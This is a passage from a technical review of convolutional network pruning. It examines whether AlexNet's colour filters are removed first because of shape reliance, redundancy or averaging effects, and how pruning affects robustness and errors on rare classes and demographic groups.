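With AlexNet's roughly even split, K is 48. There are about 2.16 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 20 filters. A set with exactly 15 colour filters combines one of 1.09 × 10¹² choices of colour filters with one of 1.71 × 10⁶ choices of five other filters. That makes 1.87 × 10¹⁸ sets, or 0.87% of the total. Adding the probabilities for 16 to 20 colour filters raises this to 1.1%.

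The next table repeats the calculation for other values of K. It includes 17 colour filters because earlier versions of the study gave that figure.

| Colour filters in the layer | Average in a random 20 | Chance of 15 or more | Chance of 17 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 7.9 | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| 48 | 10.0 | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| 58 | 12.1 | 11% | 0.9% |

The first row uses the 40% share that Rafegas and colleagues measured in the first layer of VGG-M, which also has 96 filters. The last row also includes ten edge filters with a slight tint. In that case, 15 colour filters would be unremarkable.

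The result therefore depends on how Abbasi-Asl and Yu distinguished colour filters from tinted edge filters. They don't give a count for the whole layer, but they show all its filters in order of CAR index, so someone else could label them by a single standard.

The calculation also assumes that they settled on 20 filters before seeing the order. The first 10 or the first 30 might contain a different share of colour filters.

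The share of colour filters in the second layer is less certain. Rafegas and colleagues found 30% in VGG-M. If AlexNet had the same share, about 77 of its 256 second-layer filters would be colour filters, and a random 20 would include 14 or more of them only about once in 7,000 draws. If half were colour filters, the chance would be 5%.

### Unimportant or merely interchangeable?

A low CAR index can mean that the network makes little use of a filter's information, or that other filters supply the same information. Abbasi-Asl and Yu use both explanations. They describe the colour filters as redundant, but also take their removal as a sign that shape matters more than colour.

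The count fits either explanation. AlexNet's colour filters each respond to a wide range of hues, so their responses overlap, and the network may be able to lose several and still distinguish the same colours. If the layer started with 48 colour filters, removing 15 would leave 33, or 43% of the remaining 76 filters, compared with 50% before pruning.

Other evidence suggests that networks do use colour. When Rafegas and colleagues gave VGG-M greyscale copies of a set of ImageNet photographs, its top-1 error rose from 27.5% to 51.1% and its top-5 error from 10.1% to 26.4%. Tamura found that deleting the whole colour stream of a two-stream AlexNet made it worse at recognising animate things. The first few colour filters may be easy to replace even if the network needs colour filters as a group.

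These filters may be expendable because of a property other than colour. Tamura's colour filters also tended to be coarse and weakly oriented. If the network depends most on fine, sharply oriented filters, pruning will remove mostly colour filters whether or not hue matters. Comparing the CAR indices of colour and black-and-white filters with similar spatial frequencies could separate the two explanations, but Abbasi-Asl and Yu didn't do this.

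The accuracy lost in the first 20 removals also depends on fine-tuning. Without it, accuracy fell to 54% after 14 removals, so removing all 20 must have taken it lower. With fine-tuning, the network could lose 38 filters before accuracy reached 54%. Fifteen of the first 20 filters removed were colour filters, so at least nine of the first 14 were.

### Which patterns survive in the second and third layers

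Abbasi-Asl and Yu sorted the 256 second-layer filters by eye into 20 groups with similar patterns, based on the nine image patches out of a million that most activated each filter. They then pruned until accuracy reached 54%, which removed 103 of the filters. They did the same for the third layer and removed 170 of 384. Both counts match those from the runs with fine-tuning.

The table compares the removals they report with the average for random removal.

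| Layer | Pattern | Filters in group | Removed | Average if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Diagonal | 8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 2 | Anti-diagonal (slanting the other way) | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | Curvature | 9 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | Diagonal | 7 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | Dog heads | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | Blobs | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |

The most striking result is that pruning removed none of the 14 slanted filters in the second layer. Random removal would spare all of them only about once in 1,700 tries. However, Abbasi-Asl and Yu picked out these groups after seeing which filters had survived, and with 20 groups to choose from, a few are likely to look unusual. Random removal would spare all eight diagonal filters 1.5% of the time, which is less impressive for one group out of 20.

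They suggest that the losses among dog-head and blob filters show redundancy in those groups. But pruning removed half of each group, compared with 44% of the whole layer, so neither group lost a much larger share than average.

They also found that pruning tended to leave at least one filter in each group, and took this as a sign that the method identifies redundant filters. Random removal would usually do the same. Removing 103 of 256 filters at random would eliminate an entire group of eight only 0.06% of the time, and an entire group of three only 6% of the time. The observation is therefore weak evidence that the CAR index identifies redundant filters, unless many of the groups were very small.

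### How the figures changed between versions

Two preprints from 2017 describe the same work as the 2021 article. The later preprint, *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, is from November 2017. Some of the figures differ considerably.

| | First 2017 preprint | November 2017 preprint | 2021 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour filters among the first 20, layer 1 | 17 | 17 | 15 |
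| Colour filters among the first 20, layer 2 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Filters left in layer 1 at 54%, without fine-tuning | 67 | About 80 | 82 |
| Filters removed from layer 2 at 54% | 102 | 102 | 103 |
| Groups of filters in layer 2 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Classes that lost at most 3 points, layer 2 pruned | 24% | 49% | 49% |

The count may have changed from 17 to 15 because Abbasi-Asl and Yu relabelled two filters or because a new run removed different ones. Either way, the count can easily move by two. Under the even split, this change raises the probability of such a result by chance from 0.04% to 1.1%.

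The change from 67 to 82 matters more for the practical claim. In the first preprint, accuracy fell to 54% only after 29 first-layer filters were removed, so removing the first 20 reduced accuracy little, even without fine-tuning. In the 2021 article, accuracy fell to 54% after only 14 were removed.

The share of classes that lost at most 3 points of accuracy also changed between versions. In the first preprint, it was only 18% when the first layer was smaller, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 3 points. With 25 images per class, accuracy within a class changes in steps of 4 points, so the other 82% would each have lost at least 4. Those losses alone would lower average accuracy by 3.3 points, so the remaining 18% would have had to improve on average. Perhaps the figure left out classes that improved. The later versions give a more plausible 37% to 49%, depending on the layer.

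The first preprint also names some of the classes that did worse after pruning. Most have distinctive colours, such as the European fire salamander, the lorikeet and the spiny lobster. A fire salamander is black with yellow markings, and a lorikeet is a brightly coloured parrot, so it makes sense that the network would classify them less accurately after losing colour filters. The November preprint and the 2021 article don't name these classes.

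The examples are only weak evidence that the removed filters helped with some classes. With about 25 images per class, three extra mistakes lower a class's accuracy by 12 percentage points, and among 1,000 classes, some will lose that much by chance. A better test would rank all the classes before pruning by how much they depend on colour, then compare how much accuracy they lose.

### Results for LeNet and ResNet-50

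Abbasi-Asl and Yu also pruned LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. It has 20 filters in its first layer and 50 in its second. The images are greyscale, so LeNet can't have colour filters, but it shows how much two pruning criteria can differ in which filters they remove.

Pruning the first layer by the CAR index and by outgoing weights gave similar accuracy, but when each criterion kept eight of the 20 filters, only four were the same. Two random choices of eight would share 3.2 filters on average, and four or more 39% of the time. In the second layer, the two criteria shared six of the ten filters they kept. Random choices would share two on average, and six or more only 0.2% of the time.

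A network can therefore keep its accuracy with quite different sets of first-layer filters, so the filters that pruning by the CAR index removes first aren't necessarily the only ones the network could lose. But LeNet's task is easy, and its accuracy hardly fell under any sensible criterion until very few filters remained. AlexNet's accuracy depended more on the criterion.

ResNet-50 is closer to AlexNet because it was also trained on ImageNet. After Abbasi-Asl and Yu used the CAR index to remove half of its 64 first-layer filters and then fine-tuned it, its accuracy was 72%, compared with 75% for the full network. They report that this was 15 points higher than when they chose filters by incoming or outgoing weights. Part of the gap may come from fine-tuning, since they show fine-tuned results only for the CAR index. When they removed fewer filters, the three criteria performed about equally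 well.

Abbasi-Asl and Yu suggest that ResNet-50 may have fewer redundant filters than AlexNet because its results varied less between pruning criteria. The losses from pruning don't support this, since ResNet-50 lost 3 points after halving its first layer and fine-tuning, while AlexNet lost 5 to 7 after halving a layer. Similar results across criteria could also mean that many of ResNet-50's filters are equally dispensable. Abbasi-Asl and Yu don't report how many of the removed filters were colour filters, so the experiment doesn't test whether the AlexNet finding holds for ResNet-50.

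Removing every filter from a single layer inside one of ResNet-50's blocks lowered accuracy by less than 15%, or less than 5% with fine-tuning. The block's parallel path still carried information past the missing layer, but ResNet-50 has no such path around its first layer.

### How reliable is the order of removal?

The accuracy differences that determine the order are small. Removing the first 14 filters from AlexNet lowered its accuracy by 3 points, or about 0.2 points each. On 25,000 images, that is a net loss of roughly 50 correct answers per filter.

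The net loss combines changes in both directions. Suppose removing a filter makes 300 right answers wrong and 250 wrong answers right. The net loss is 50 images, but if the changes are independent, its standard error is about √550, or 23 images. A filter with a true net loss of 25 images could easily have a larger measured loss than one with a true net loss of 50. A different half of the images would probably give a different pruning order, and one early change can affect every later round.

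Random errors of this kind mix the order without favouring colour filters, so they would be more likely to hide a real difference between colour and edge filters than to create one. Biased labels are a more serious concern. Abbasi-Asl and Yu don't mention hiding the order of removal from the person who labelled the filters, and someone who expected colour filters to go first might have labelled doubtful cases to fit that expectation.

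Abbasi-Asl and Yu acknowledge that the greedy procedure may miss the best set of filters to remove. A search over sets might find one with fewer colour filters and the same accuracy.

Retraining could also change the result, because different starting weights produce different filters, arranged differently. In Tamura's 16 two-stream AlexNets, for instance, the colour indices of the two streams differed significantly in only 12. The 1.1% figure describes a random choice among the filters of one network, not the probability that a newly trained AlexNet would show the same preference.

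### Has anyone repeated the finding?

No published study appears to have counted the colour filters removed from another network, from a second trained AlexNet, or by another pruning criterion. Hubens, Mancas and colleagues (2022) come closest in *Improve Convolutional Neural Network Pruning by Maximizing Filter Variety*, where they show which of AlexNet's first-layer filters remain after they remove half of them.

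Hubens and colleagues used two common criteria: the L1 norm and movement pruning, which keeps the filters whose summed absolute weights grew most during training. Both kept some filters with nearly identical patterns and removed some rare ones. This is not surprising, because neither criterion measures what a filter adds to the others. Their picture highlights three groups of similar filters, but they don't count colour filters, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier finding.

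To preserve variety, they generated an image for each filter by feature visualisation, grouped similar images automatically, and kept one filter from each group. This method could keep different filters than the CAR index would. For example, grouping may keep one red-green filter and one blue-yellow filter because their images look different, even if the network would lose little accuracy without them.

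When all the layers of a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18 were pruned, adding the grouping step improved accuracy in most tests, by up to about 5 points. This is evidence that variety is worth preserving somewhere in the network, but not necessarily in the first layer.

A new test could use Tamura's colour index or the colour correlations that Kihara and colleagues calculated instead of labels assigned by eye. Neither study pruned individual filters. At 45 minutes per round, removing the first 20 filters from AlexNet takes only about 15 hours on the graphics card that Abbasi-Asl and Yu used.

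## Can a network recognise objects without its colour filters?

Abbasi-Asl and Yu argue that pruning removes AlexNet's colour filters early because shape is important for recognising objects. Pruning may also remove them early because they duplicate one another more than edge filters do, because later layers can recover colour from the filters that remain, or because average accuracy hides large losses in the few classes that depend on colour.

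| Explanation | If a few colour filters go | If all colour goes |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matters more | Small loss | Small loss |
| Colour filters duplicate one another | Small loss | Large loss |
| Later layers recover colour | Small loss, especially after fine-tuning | Large loss, with nothing left to recover it from |
| The average hides some classes | Large loss in a few classes | Larger loss in the same classes |

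Most of the evidence comes from experiments that take the colour out of photographs, because this is easier than identifying and deleting a network's colour filters.

### Switching off a colour stream

Tamura came close to deleting the colour filters as a group. In the original AlexNet, the third convolutional layer takes activation maps from both halves of the network. Tamura's version keeps two streams separate through all five convolutional layers and joins them only in the fully connected layers. Each stream has 64 first-layer filters. Tamura trained 16 of these networks on ImageNet, starting from different random weights and with some variation in the training settings.

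In all 16 networks, colour-selective filters tended to be coarse and weakly oriented. The two streams differed in colour index in 12 networks, in orientation index in ten and in preferred frequency in ten. In the eight networks with all three differences, the more colourful stream was also coarser and less oriented. In one network, the median colour index was 0.46 in one stream and 0.005 in the other, and the mean preferred frequencies were 0.56 and 1.91 cycles per filter. How sharply the streams separated was almost uncorrelated with the network's accuracy (r = 0.03).

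Tamura then deleted one stream at a time by setting its final output to zero, without retraining. In the network described in most detail, top-5 accuracy fell from 0.52 to 0.22 without stream 1 and to 0.29 without stream 2. (These may really be top-1 figures, since an ordinary AlexNet scores about 57% on top-1 and 82% on top-5.)

Tamura ranked all 1,000 classes by how much accuracy they lost and compared the 398 animal classes with the 602 others. The comparison gives the probability that a randomly chosen animal class lost more accuracy than a randomly chosen non-animal class, so 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.54 after deleting stream 1, which was not significant by the study's standard, and 0.67 after deleting stream 2.

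The text doesn't state which of these two streams was the colour one. It was probably stream 2, because Tamura concludes that colour streams mainly serve animal classes while shape streams serve both kinds. If so, the network lost 23 points without its colour stream and 30 without its shape stream, so it relied more on shape but still needed colour.

The inference could be wrong, because a stream's colour index correlated only moderately with its animal score (r = 0.59 across 32 streams). The streams also come in pairs, and a high animal score in one usually meant a low score in its partner (r = −0.91), so the sample is closer to 16 independent cases than to 32. Streams with higher animal scores also tended to be less selective for orientation (r = −0.48), so colour may not be the only property that matters.

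Deleting a stream removes five layers of filters, not just the first, and half of the input to the fully connected layers. That would do serious damage even if both streams had the same mix of filters. Deleting half of each stream would have been a useful comparison. Tamura did try replacing a stream's output with its average instead of zero. The animal scores hardly changed (r = 0.96 between the two methods), so they don't merely reflect a drop in overall activity.

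### Greyscale photographs in networks trained on colour

Greyscale photographs offer a cleaner test because they leave every filter in place. A filter whose red, green and blue sheets cancel out, such as the blue-yellow edge filter described earlier, outputs the same constant for every grey patch. Greyscale images therefore disable all the pure colour filters at once. Mixed filters lose only their information about hue, so a tinted edge filter still responds to edges.

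De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, tested trained networks on altered versions of 49,101 ImageNet validation images. The table shows top-1 accuracy for four of the networks, including EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more recent convolutional network.

| Network | Original | Greyscale | Only 64 colours | Blue channel only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 32.6% | 54.7% | 0.9% |
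| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 57.3% | 70.2% | 9.6% |
| ResNet | 78.3% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 18.6% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8% | 79.7% | 82.9% | 61.6% |

AlexNet lost 24 points without colour, whereas it had lost only 3 after its first 14 filters, most of them colour filters, were pruned. The two results come from different versions of AlexNet (the one De and Pedersen used has 64 first-layer filters), but the gap is large. We would expect such a gap if the first colour filters pruned were easy to replace but the group as a whole was not. The gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that AlexNet makes little use of colour.

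The greyscale conversion probably exaggerates the loss somewhat. De and Pedersen set the saturation to zero and left the "value" unchanged, so each pixel takes the largest of its red, green and blue values. Blue (0, 0, 200) and yellow (200, 200, 0) then become the same grey, and the edge between them disappears. Weighting the channels by how bright they look to people would instead make the blue about 23 and the yellow about 175, preserving the edge. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be due to lost shape information rather than lost colour.

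Reducing each picture to 64 colours lowered AlexNet's score by only 2 points, so it doesn't need fine distinctions of hue, and a few colour filters might be enough. Keeping only the blue channel hurt performance severely. De and Pedersen report that the networks classified many of the blue pictures as jellyfish, other underwater subjects or dimly lit night scenes. This test also changes brightness and contrast, so it can't show how much colour alone contributes, but it suggests that wrong colours can hurt recognition more than missing colour does.

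In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) trained ResNet-18s from scratch on colour images from several collections. They then tested the networks on greyscale images and on images with swapped colour channels, in which a red strawberry turns blue.

| Image collection | Original colours | Greyscale | Swapped channels |
|---|---|---|---|
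| Flowers (102 types) | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| Birds (200 species) | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| Pets (37 breeds) | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% |

Accuracy fell by 75 points for flowers but by only 6 for STL-10, whose classes are broad. Three other architectures showed a similar pattern, so how much a network relies on colour seems to depend more on the images and classes than on its design. The review *Benefits of high-magnification and color information in computational pathology* (2026) cites similar results by Buhrmester and colleagues, who found that testing colour-trained networks on greyscale images raised the error by about 8% on CIFAR-10 and had little effect on telling people from background.

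This variation gives some support to the fourth explanation, since ImageNet contains both flower-like and car-like classes. A small drop in average accuracy can hide large losses in a few classes. If AlexNet's accuracy fell from 57% to zero in 50 of its 1,000 classes and stayed the same in the rest, the average would drop by less than 3 points. But whichever layer Abbasi-Asl and Yu pruned, more than half of the classes lost over 3 points. Some of those losses will be due to chance, but nothing suggests that they were limited to a few colourful classes.

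### Networks that learn without colour

A network trained on colour images may rely on colour even where shape would be enough. Testing it on greyscale images measures that reliance. Finding out how much the task itself needs colour requires training a network on greyscale images from the start.

Funt and Zhu (2018), in *Does Colour Really Matter?*, compared ResNet-50 classifiers for full-colour images, greyscale images, and images with the reduced colours that a colour-blind person sees. They apparently trained a separate classifier for each kind of image, since they refer to a "full-colour classifier" and a "grayscale classifier". The error rate was only 12% higher for greyscale, and they conclude that colour is useful but far from crucial. They don't make clear whether the 12% is relative, which would raise an error rate of, say, 25% to 28%, or in percentage points, which would raise it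 to 37% and make colour look much more important.

In some of the pictures that only the full-colour classifier got right, the object's own colour was crucial. But Funt and Zhu suspect that colour matters even more for separating an object from its background and for working out which of two objects is in front. If so, colour filters also help the network recognise shape, and the distinction between "shape" and "colour" filters is less clear than it appears from the pruning result.

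Results for other tasks differ. Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) found in *What's color got to do with it?* that face-recognition networks trained on greyscale photographs are virtually as accurate as those trained on colour ones, even when the test photographs are in colour. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (2023), networks trained on colour images were more accurate than those trained on greyscale ones, however much the researchers blurred the training images.

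In a more extreme experiment, Kihara and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 from scratch on edge drawings of the ImageNet photographs, made with a standard edge-detection algorithm. The drawings have no colour or shading but keep the outlines of texture. The network classified 55.8% of the drawings correctly, compared with 73.9% for an ordinary ResNet-34 on the photographs. Edges alone are evidently enough to achieve most of the ordinary network's accuracy.

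They then used the edge network as a teacher for another ResNet-34, which learned from photographs but partly imitated the teacher's predictions. This student reached 71.1% on normal photographs. When the researchers rotated all the hues in an image by the same angle, its accuracy averaged 66.1% over ten angles, while the ordinary network's fell to 61.8%. So a network can become much less dependent on particular colours while losing about 3 points of accuracy on normal photographs. Training can also make a network more dependent on them. A ResNet-34 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input scored 11 points lower than the ordinary network on the rotated hues.

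The clearest case of a network learning to rely on colour through training is in robotics. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tests models that control a robot from camera images and instructions. On one set of simulated tasks, an ordinary model's success rate fell from 89.4% in colour to 10.0% in grey. A model trained with random variations in the images scored 89.8% in colour and 90.5% in grey. The paper treats the second result as a fault, because the model had learned to ignore colour altogether and would fail when two objects differ only in colour. The score didn't reveal this because the standard tasks rarely include such objects. A pruned network could have the same fault without it showing in ImageNet accuracy.

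The first explanation, the importance of shape, can therefore only be part of the reason that pruning removed colour filters first. Shape is enough for most of the classification task, as Abbasi-Asl and Yu suggest, but they pruned a network that had learned to use colour, and such networks lose a good deal of accuracy without it.

### Which colour, or only that colours differ?

A network may need to see that two neighbouring areas differ in colour without needing to know which colours they are. In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal built a first layer that can do only the former. Each unit applies one pattern of weights w to the red, green and blue grids separately, takes the absolute value of each result, and adds them up:

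output = Σ α_c |w · (p_c − average of p_c)| + b

Here p_c is the patch in colour channel c, α_c is a positive weight for that channel, and b is the bias. Suppose w is −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and every α_c is 1. An edge from blue (0, 0, 200) to yellow (200, 200, 0) gives differences of 200, 200 and −200, whose absolute values add up to 600 for each pair of pixels. An edge from magenta (200, 0, 200) to green (0, 200, 0) gives −200, 200 and −200, which also add up to 600. The unit detects both edges but can't tell them apart. The three channels had roughly equal weights in the trained layer, so this is close to what happened.

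Networks with such a first layer kept between 84% and 99% of the accuracy of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a small VGG's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.5%, or from 82.3% to 81.1% when both versions had trained on images with randomly shifted colours. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, a ResNet's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 44.1%. The loss is larger with more classes, as in the comparison of flowers with STL-10. The modified networks were far more stable, however. Turning the CIFAR-10 pictures into photographic negatives cut the ordinary VGG's accuracy to 32.7%, while the modified VGG still reached 76.3%.

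Results from Singh and colleagues support the same conclusion. They took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on flowers while randomly swapping the colour channels, and then finished the training with normal colours. It scored 97.2% on normal flowers, 96.2% with swapped channels and 85.4% in greyscale. The network barely relied on which colour was which, but its accuracy still fell by about 12 points when greyscale removed the differences between colours. For birds, the figures were 71.5%, 69.9% and 45.4%.

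If a network can largely do without absolute colour but not without colour contrast, then a filter that responds to a plain patch of one hue should be easier to remove than one that responds to a boundary between two hues. Abbasi-Asl and Yu put both kinds in one group, so their count of 15 colour filters among the first 20 can't confirm this. A reader could check it using their picture of all 96 filters in order of importance.

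### Do the remaining filters make up for the missing ones?

The remaining filters could replace a deleted colour filter if one of them already does nearly the same job, or if later layers can combine several of them to get the same information.

The evidence that colour filters duplicate the same shapes is indirect. Le and Kayal compared pictures of the 64 first-layer filters in an ordinary network and in one with their colour-blind edge units. The ordinary network had several filters for the same diagonal edge, such as one from deep orange to light blue and another from light orange to deep blue. It also had eight versions of a circle with a darker surround, while the network with edge units had two. The edge units covered a greater variety of shapes. Le and Kayal judged this by eye from one pair of networks trained on CIFAR-10, and filters that share a shape may still carry different information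 about hue.

Another reason to expect colour filters to overlap is that they are coarse. Filters made only of waves with at most one cycle across the filter, horizontally or vertically, can combine just five independent patterns: a flat one, and two phases each of a horizontal and a vertical wave. Colour contrast can vary in two directions, roughly red-green and blue-yellow, so there are ten independent colour patterns. If a layer had 48 such colour filters, at least 38 would be weighted sums of the others before the ReLU. With up to three cycles in any direction, there are 29 independent patterns in brightness alone. Real filters aren't limited to a few pure waves, and most colour filters respond to brightness too, so these numbers are only a guide. But the mean frequencies that Tamura measured in one network, 0.56 cycles per filter for colour filters and 1.91 for edge filters, suggest that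 colour filters can differ from each other in fewer ways than edge filters can.

The same study found that colour and edge filters also overlap. Tamura measured how differently each stream responded to the two photographs in every possible pair from a set of 1,000, then correlated the streams' results. In the first layer, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 in all 16 networks, whether or not the streams differed in colour selectivity. Photographs that produced similar responses in the colour filters mostly did so in the edge filters too. By the fifth layer, the typical correlation had fallen to 0.33.

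Later layers could in principle recover colour because many edge filters have a slight tint. Suppose one such filter computes 2R + G + B at some position and another computes R + 2G + B, where R, G and B are the pixel's colour values. For an orange pixel (200, 100, 0), they give 500 and 400. Subtracting the second from the first gives R − G = 100, which is a red-green signal. The next layer can only do this subtraction if it has suitable weights, so if this explanation is right, fine-tuning should help a lot. Fine-tuning with the surviving first-layer filters frozen did raise the number of filters AlexNet could lose, from 14 to 38. However, the later layers might have learned to rely more on shape instead, and the accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

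Later layers may be able to concentrate colour that is thinly spread in the first. In one of Tamura's networks, the median colour index was close to zero in both first-layer streams (0.007 and 0.019), yet the images generated for later filters were clearly more colourful in one stream than in the other. But this network had learned that arrangement from the start, which is easier than adapting to the deletion of colour filters. Engilberge and colleagues also found that generated images are an unreliable guide to colour.

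Networks can infer an object's typical colour from a greyscale image, but this doesn't explain how they recognise the object without colour. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) describes tests with probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a layer's activations. From greyscale images, probes could read an object's typical colour well above the baseline of always guessing the most common answer. When objects were given an unusual colour before the pictures were turned grey, the probes still found the typical colour but did hardly better than the baseline at finding the actual one. The networks had inferred the colour from features of the object, much as a person knows that a grey banana is probably yellow. Colour inferred in this way can't do much to help identify the object, because the network must already have largely identified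 it.

### Pruning colour filters on purpose

If a network will only receive greyscale images, its pure colour filters are useless. One can find them without testing accuracy by looking for filters whose red, green and blue weights add up to nearly zero at each position.

In *Filter pruning by image channel reduction in pre-trained convolutional neural networks*, Chung and Won (2020) compressed a VGG-16 for two tasks in which colour hardly matters, recognising emotions in faces and reading house numbers. They fed the network a single brightness channel, pruned first-layer filters that were more sensitive to colour than to brightness, compressed the later layers, and fine-tuned the network on greyscale images. On the faces, the compressed network used 10.5 billion fewer operations per image than a version fine-tuned on colour images, and accuracy stayed at around 84%.

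Most of that saving can't come from the colour filters. For images of the standard size, VGG-16's first layer needs 0.09 billion multiplications and its second layer needs 1.85 billion. Even if additions count separately, deleting every first-layer filter would save less than 4 billion operations in these two layers. Chung and Won say that pruning the first layer makes the layers after it much easier to compress. That would fit with colour filters feeding their own set of later filters, as they do in AlexNet and InceptionV1. The experiment shows that a network can do without colour filters when its task doesn't involve colour and it is retrained. For ImageNet, where some classes depend on colour, nobody seems to have deleted all the first-layer colour filters and fine-tuned the rest of the network.

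## Does pruning harm robustness or rare cases that average accuracy hides?

Heavy pruning can leave a network's average accuracy almost unchanged but make it clearly worse on noisy images and some kinds of photograph. Most of the evidence comes from removing individual weights throughout a network, so it doesn't show what happens when filters are removed from the first layer. Researchers studying the first layer have mostly asked which filters make a network robust.

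### Three tests of robustness

Common corruptions include noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. ImageNet-C, the usual test set, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity, and CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10.

A shift in source or style replaces the usual photographs with other pictures of the same kinds of object, such as sketches, silhouettes or photographs taken from a different distance. The altered-colour tests described earlier fall between a corruption and a shift in style.

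Small deliberate perturbations, or adversarial attacks, change an image in whatever way most increases the network's error. If x is the image, δ the perturbation and L the loss, the attacker tries to

maximise L(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

A common limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which lets a red value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108.

An attack does more damage than random noise of the same size. If it can change each pixel by at most ε, it can shift a filter's dot product by up to ε Σ|wᵢ|, by raising pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. The toy edge filter with rows of −1, 0, 1 has an L1 norm of 6, so an attack with a limit of 8 can shift its dot product by 48. If each pixel moved up or down by 8 at random, the changes would partly cancel, and the typical shift would be 8 × √6, or about 20. The gap grows with filter size. For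 363 weights of equal magnitude, as many as in an AlexNet filter, the attack's effect is 19 times the typical random one.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose a network classifies 76 out of 100 photographs correctly both before and after pruning. If it fails on the same 24 photographs each time, pruning has not caused any new errors. If it fails on 24 entirely different photographs after pruning, the results for 48 photographs have changed, with 24 newly wrong and 24 newly right, even though average accuracy is still 76%.

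Networks that start from different random weights make different mistakes, so some disagreement between them is normal. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) therefore trained 30 ResNet-50s on ImageNet for each level of pruning and compared the groups. They pruned the smallest weights across the whole network during training.

A class counted as affected if its accuracy, relative to the network's average, differed significantly between the groups of pruned and unpruned networks. An image counted as affected if the two groups' most common predictions differed.

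| Weights removed | Top-1 accuracy | Classes affected (of 1,000) | Images affected (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The first row of pruned networks is weak evidence of an effect, because the significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate and about 50 classes would count as affected even if pruning did nothing. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers, which hardly changes a network, gave 58 affected classes and 2,019 affected images. The evidence becomes strong at 70% pruning, where more than a third of the classes were affected although average accuracy had fallen by only 1.7 points. Some of these classes did relatively better after pruning, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

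This is better evidence than the class losses in the pruned AlexNet, which came from a single network and about 25 images per class. The effect also depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, no level of pruning affected more than two of the ten classes.

The affected images were difficult to begin with. At 90% pruning, unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 81% of the rest. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images without telling them which ones pruning had affected:

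| Description | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 44% | 9% |
| Shows several objects | 59% | 40% |
| Has a wrong or inadequate label | 20% | 9% |
| Is blurred, black and white, or otherwise degraded | 14% | 14% |

Some of the change is therefore harmless. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a network that switches from one answer to the other hasn't become worse at recognizing objects. But confusing two similar species of crab is a mistake, and the averages hide it. The last row provides no evidence that weight pruning reduced accuracy especially sharply on black-and-white photographs, though that row combines them with several other kinds of image.

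### Uneven errors between groups of people

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) studied a case where unequal errors matter more. They trained ResNet-18s to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%.

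The study gives the errors of the pruned networks as relative increases. Converted into rates, they are:

| Error | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond, but classified as blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond, but classified as not blond | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the error rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. It roughly doubled for older men, from 1.1% to 2.3%. They conclude that pruning preserves average accuracy by sacrificing accuracy on rare groups.

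The other rows fit that conclusion less well. Pruning made the networks miss more blond people of both sexes, but the increase was larger for women, in both percentage points and relative terms. Total errors rose by about a quarter for each sex. Pruning clearly distributed the new errors unevenly, but which sex it affected more depends on the type of error counted.

*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), a later study of the same photographs, used long training runs because they gave higher accuracy and less bias. Some of the unevenness in the 2020 results might therefore disappear with more training.

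### Pruned networks often lose robustness first

Hooker and colleagues also tested their pruned ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C in the 2019 study. The table shows some of the results.

| Images | Unpruned | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| Changed brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% |
| Fog | 56.2% | 54.5% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise (small random changes to every pixel) | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% |
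| Impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% |

At 90% pruning, the extra loss of robustness was mostly to noise. Accuracy fell by 13 to 17 percentage points on images with the three kinds of noise tested. It fell by 4 to 6 points on images with other corruptions, hardly more than the 4 points lost on ordinary photographs. The 40% drop that later papers quote is the relative loss for impulse noise, where accuracy fell from 42.2% to 25.3%.

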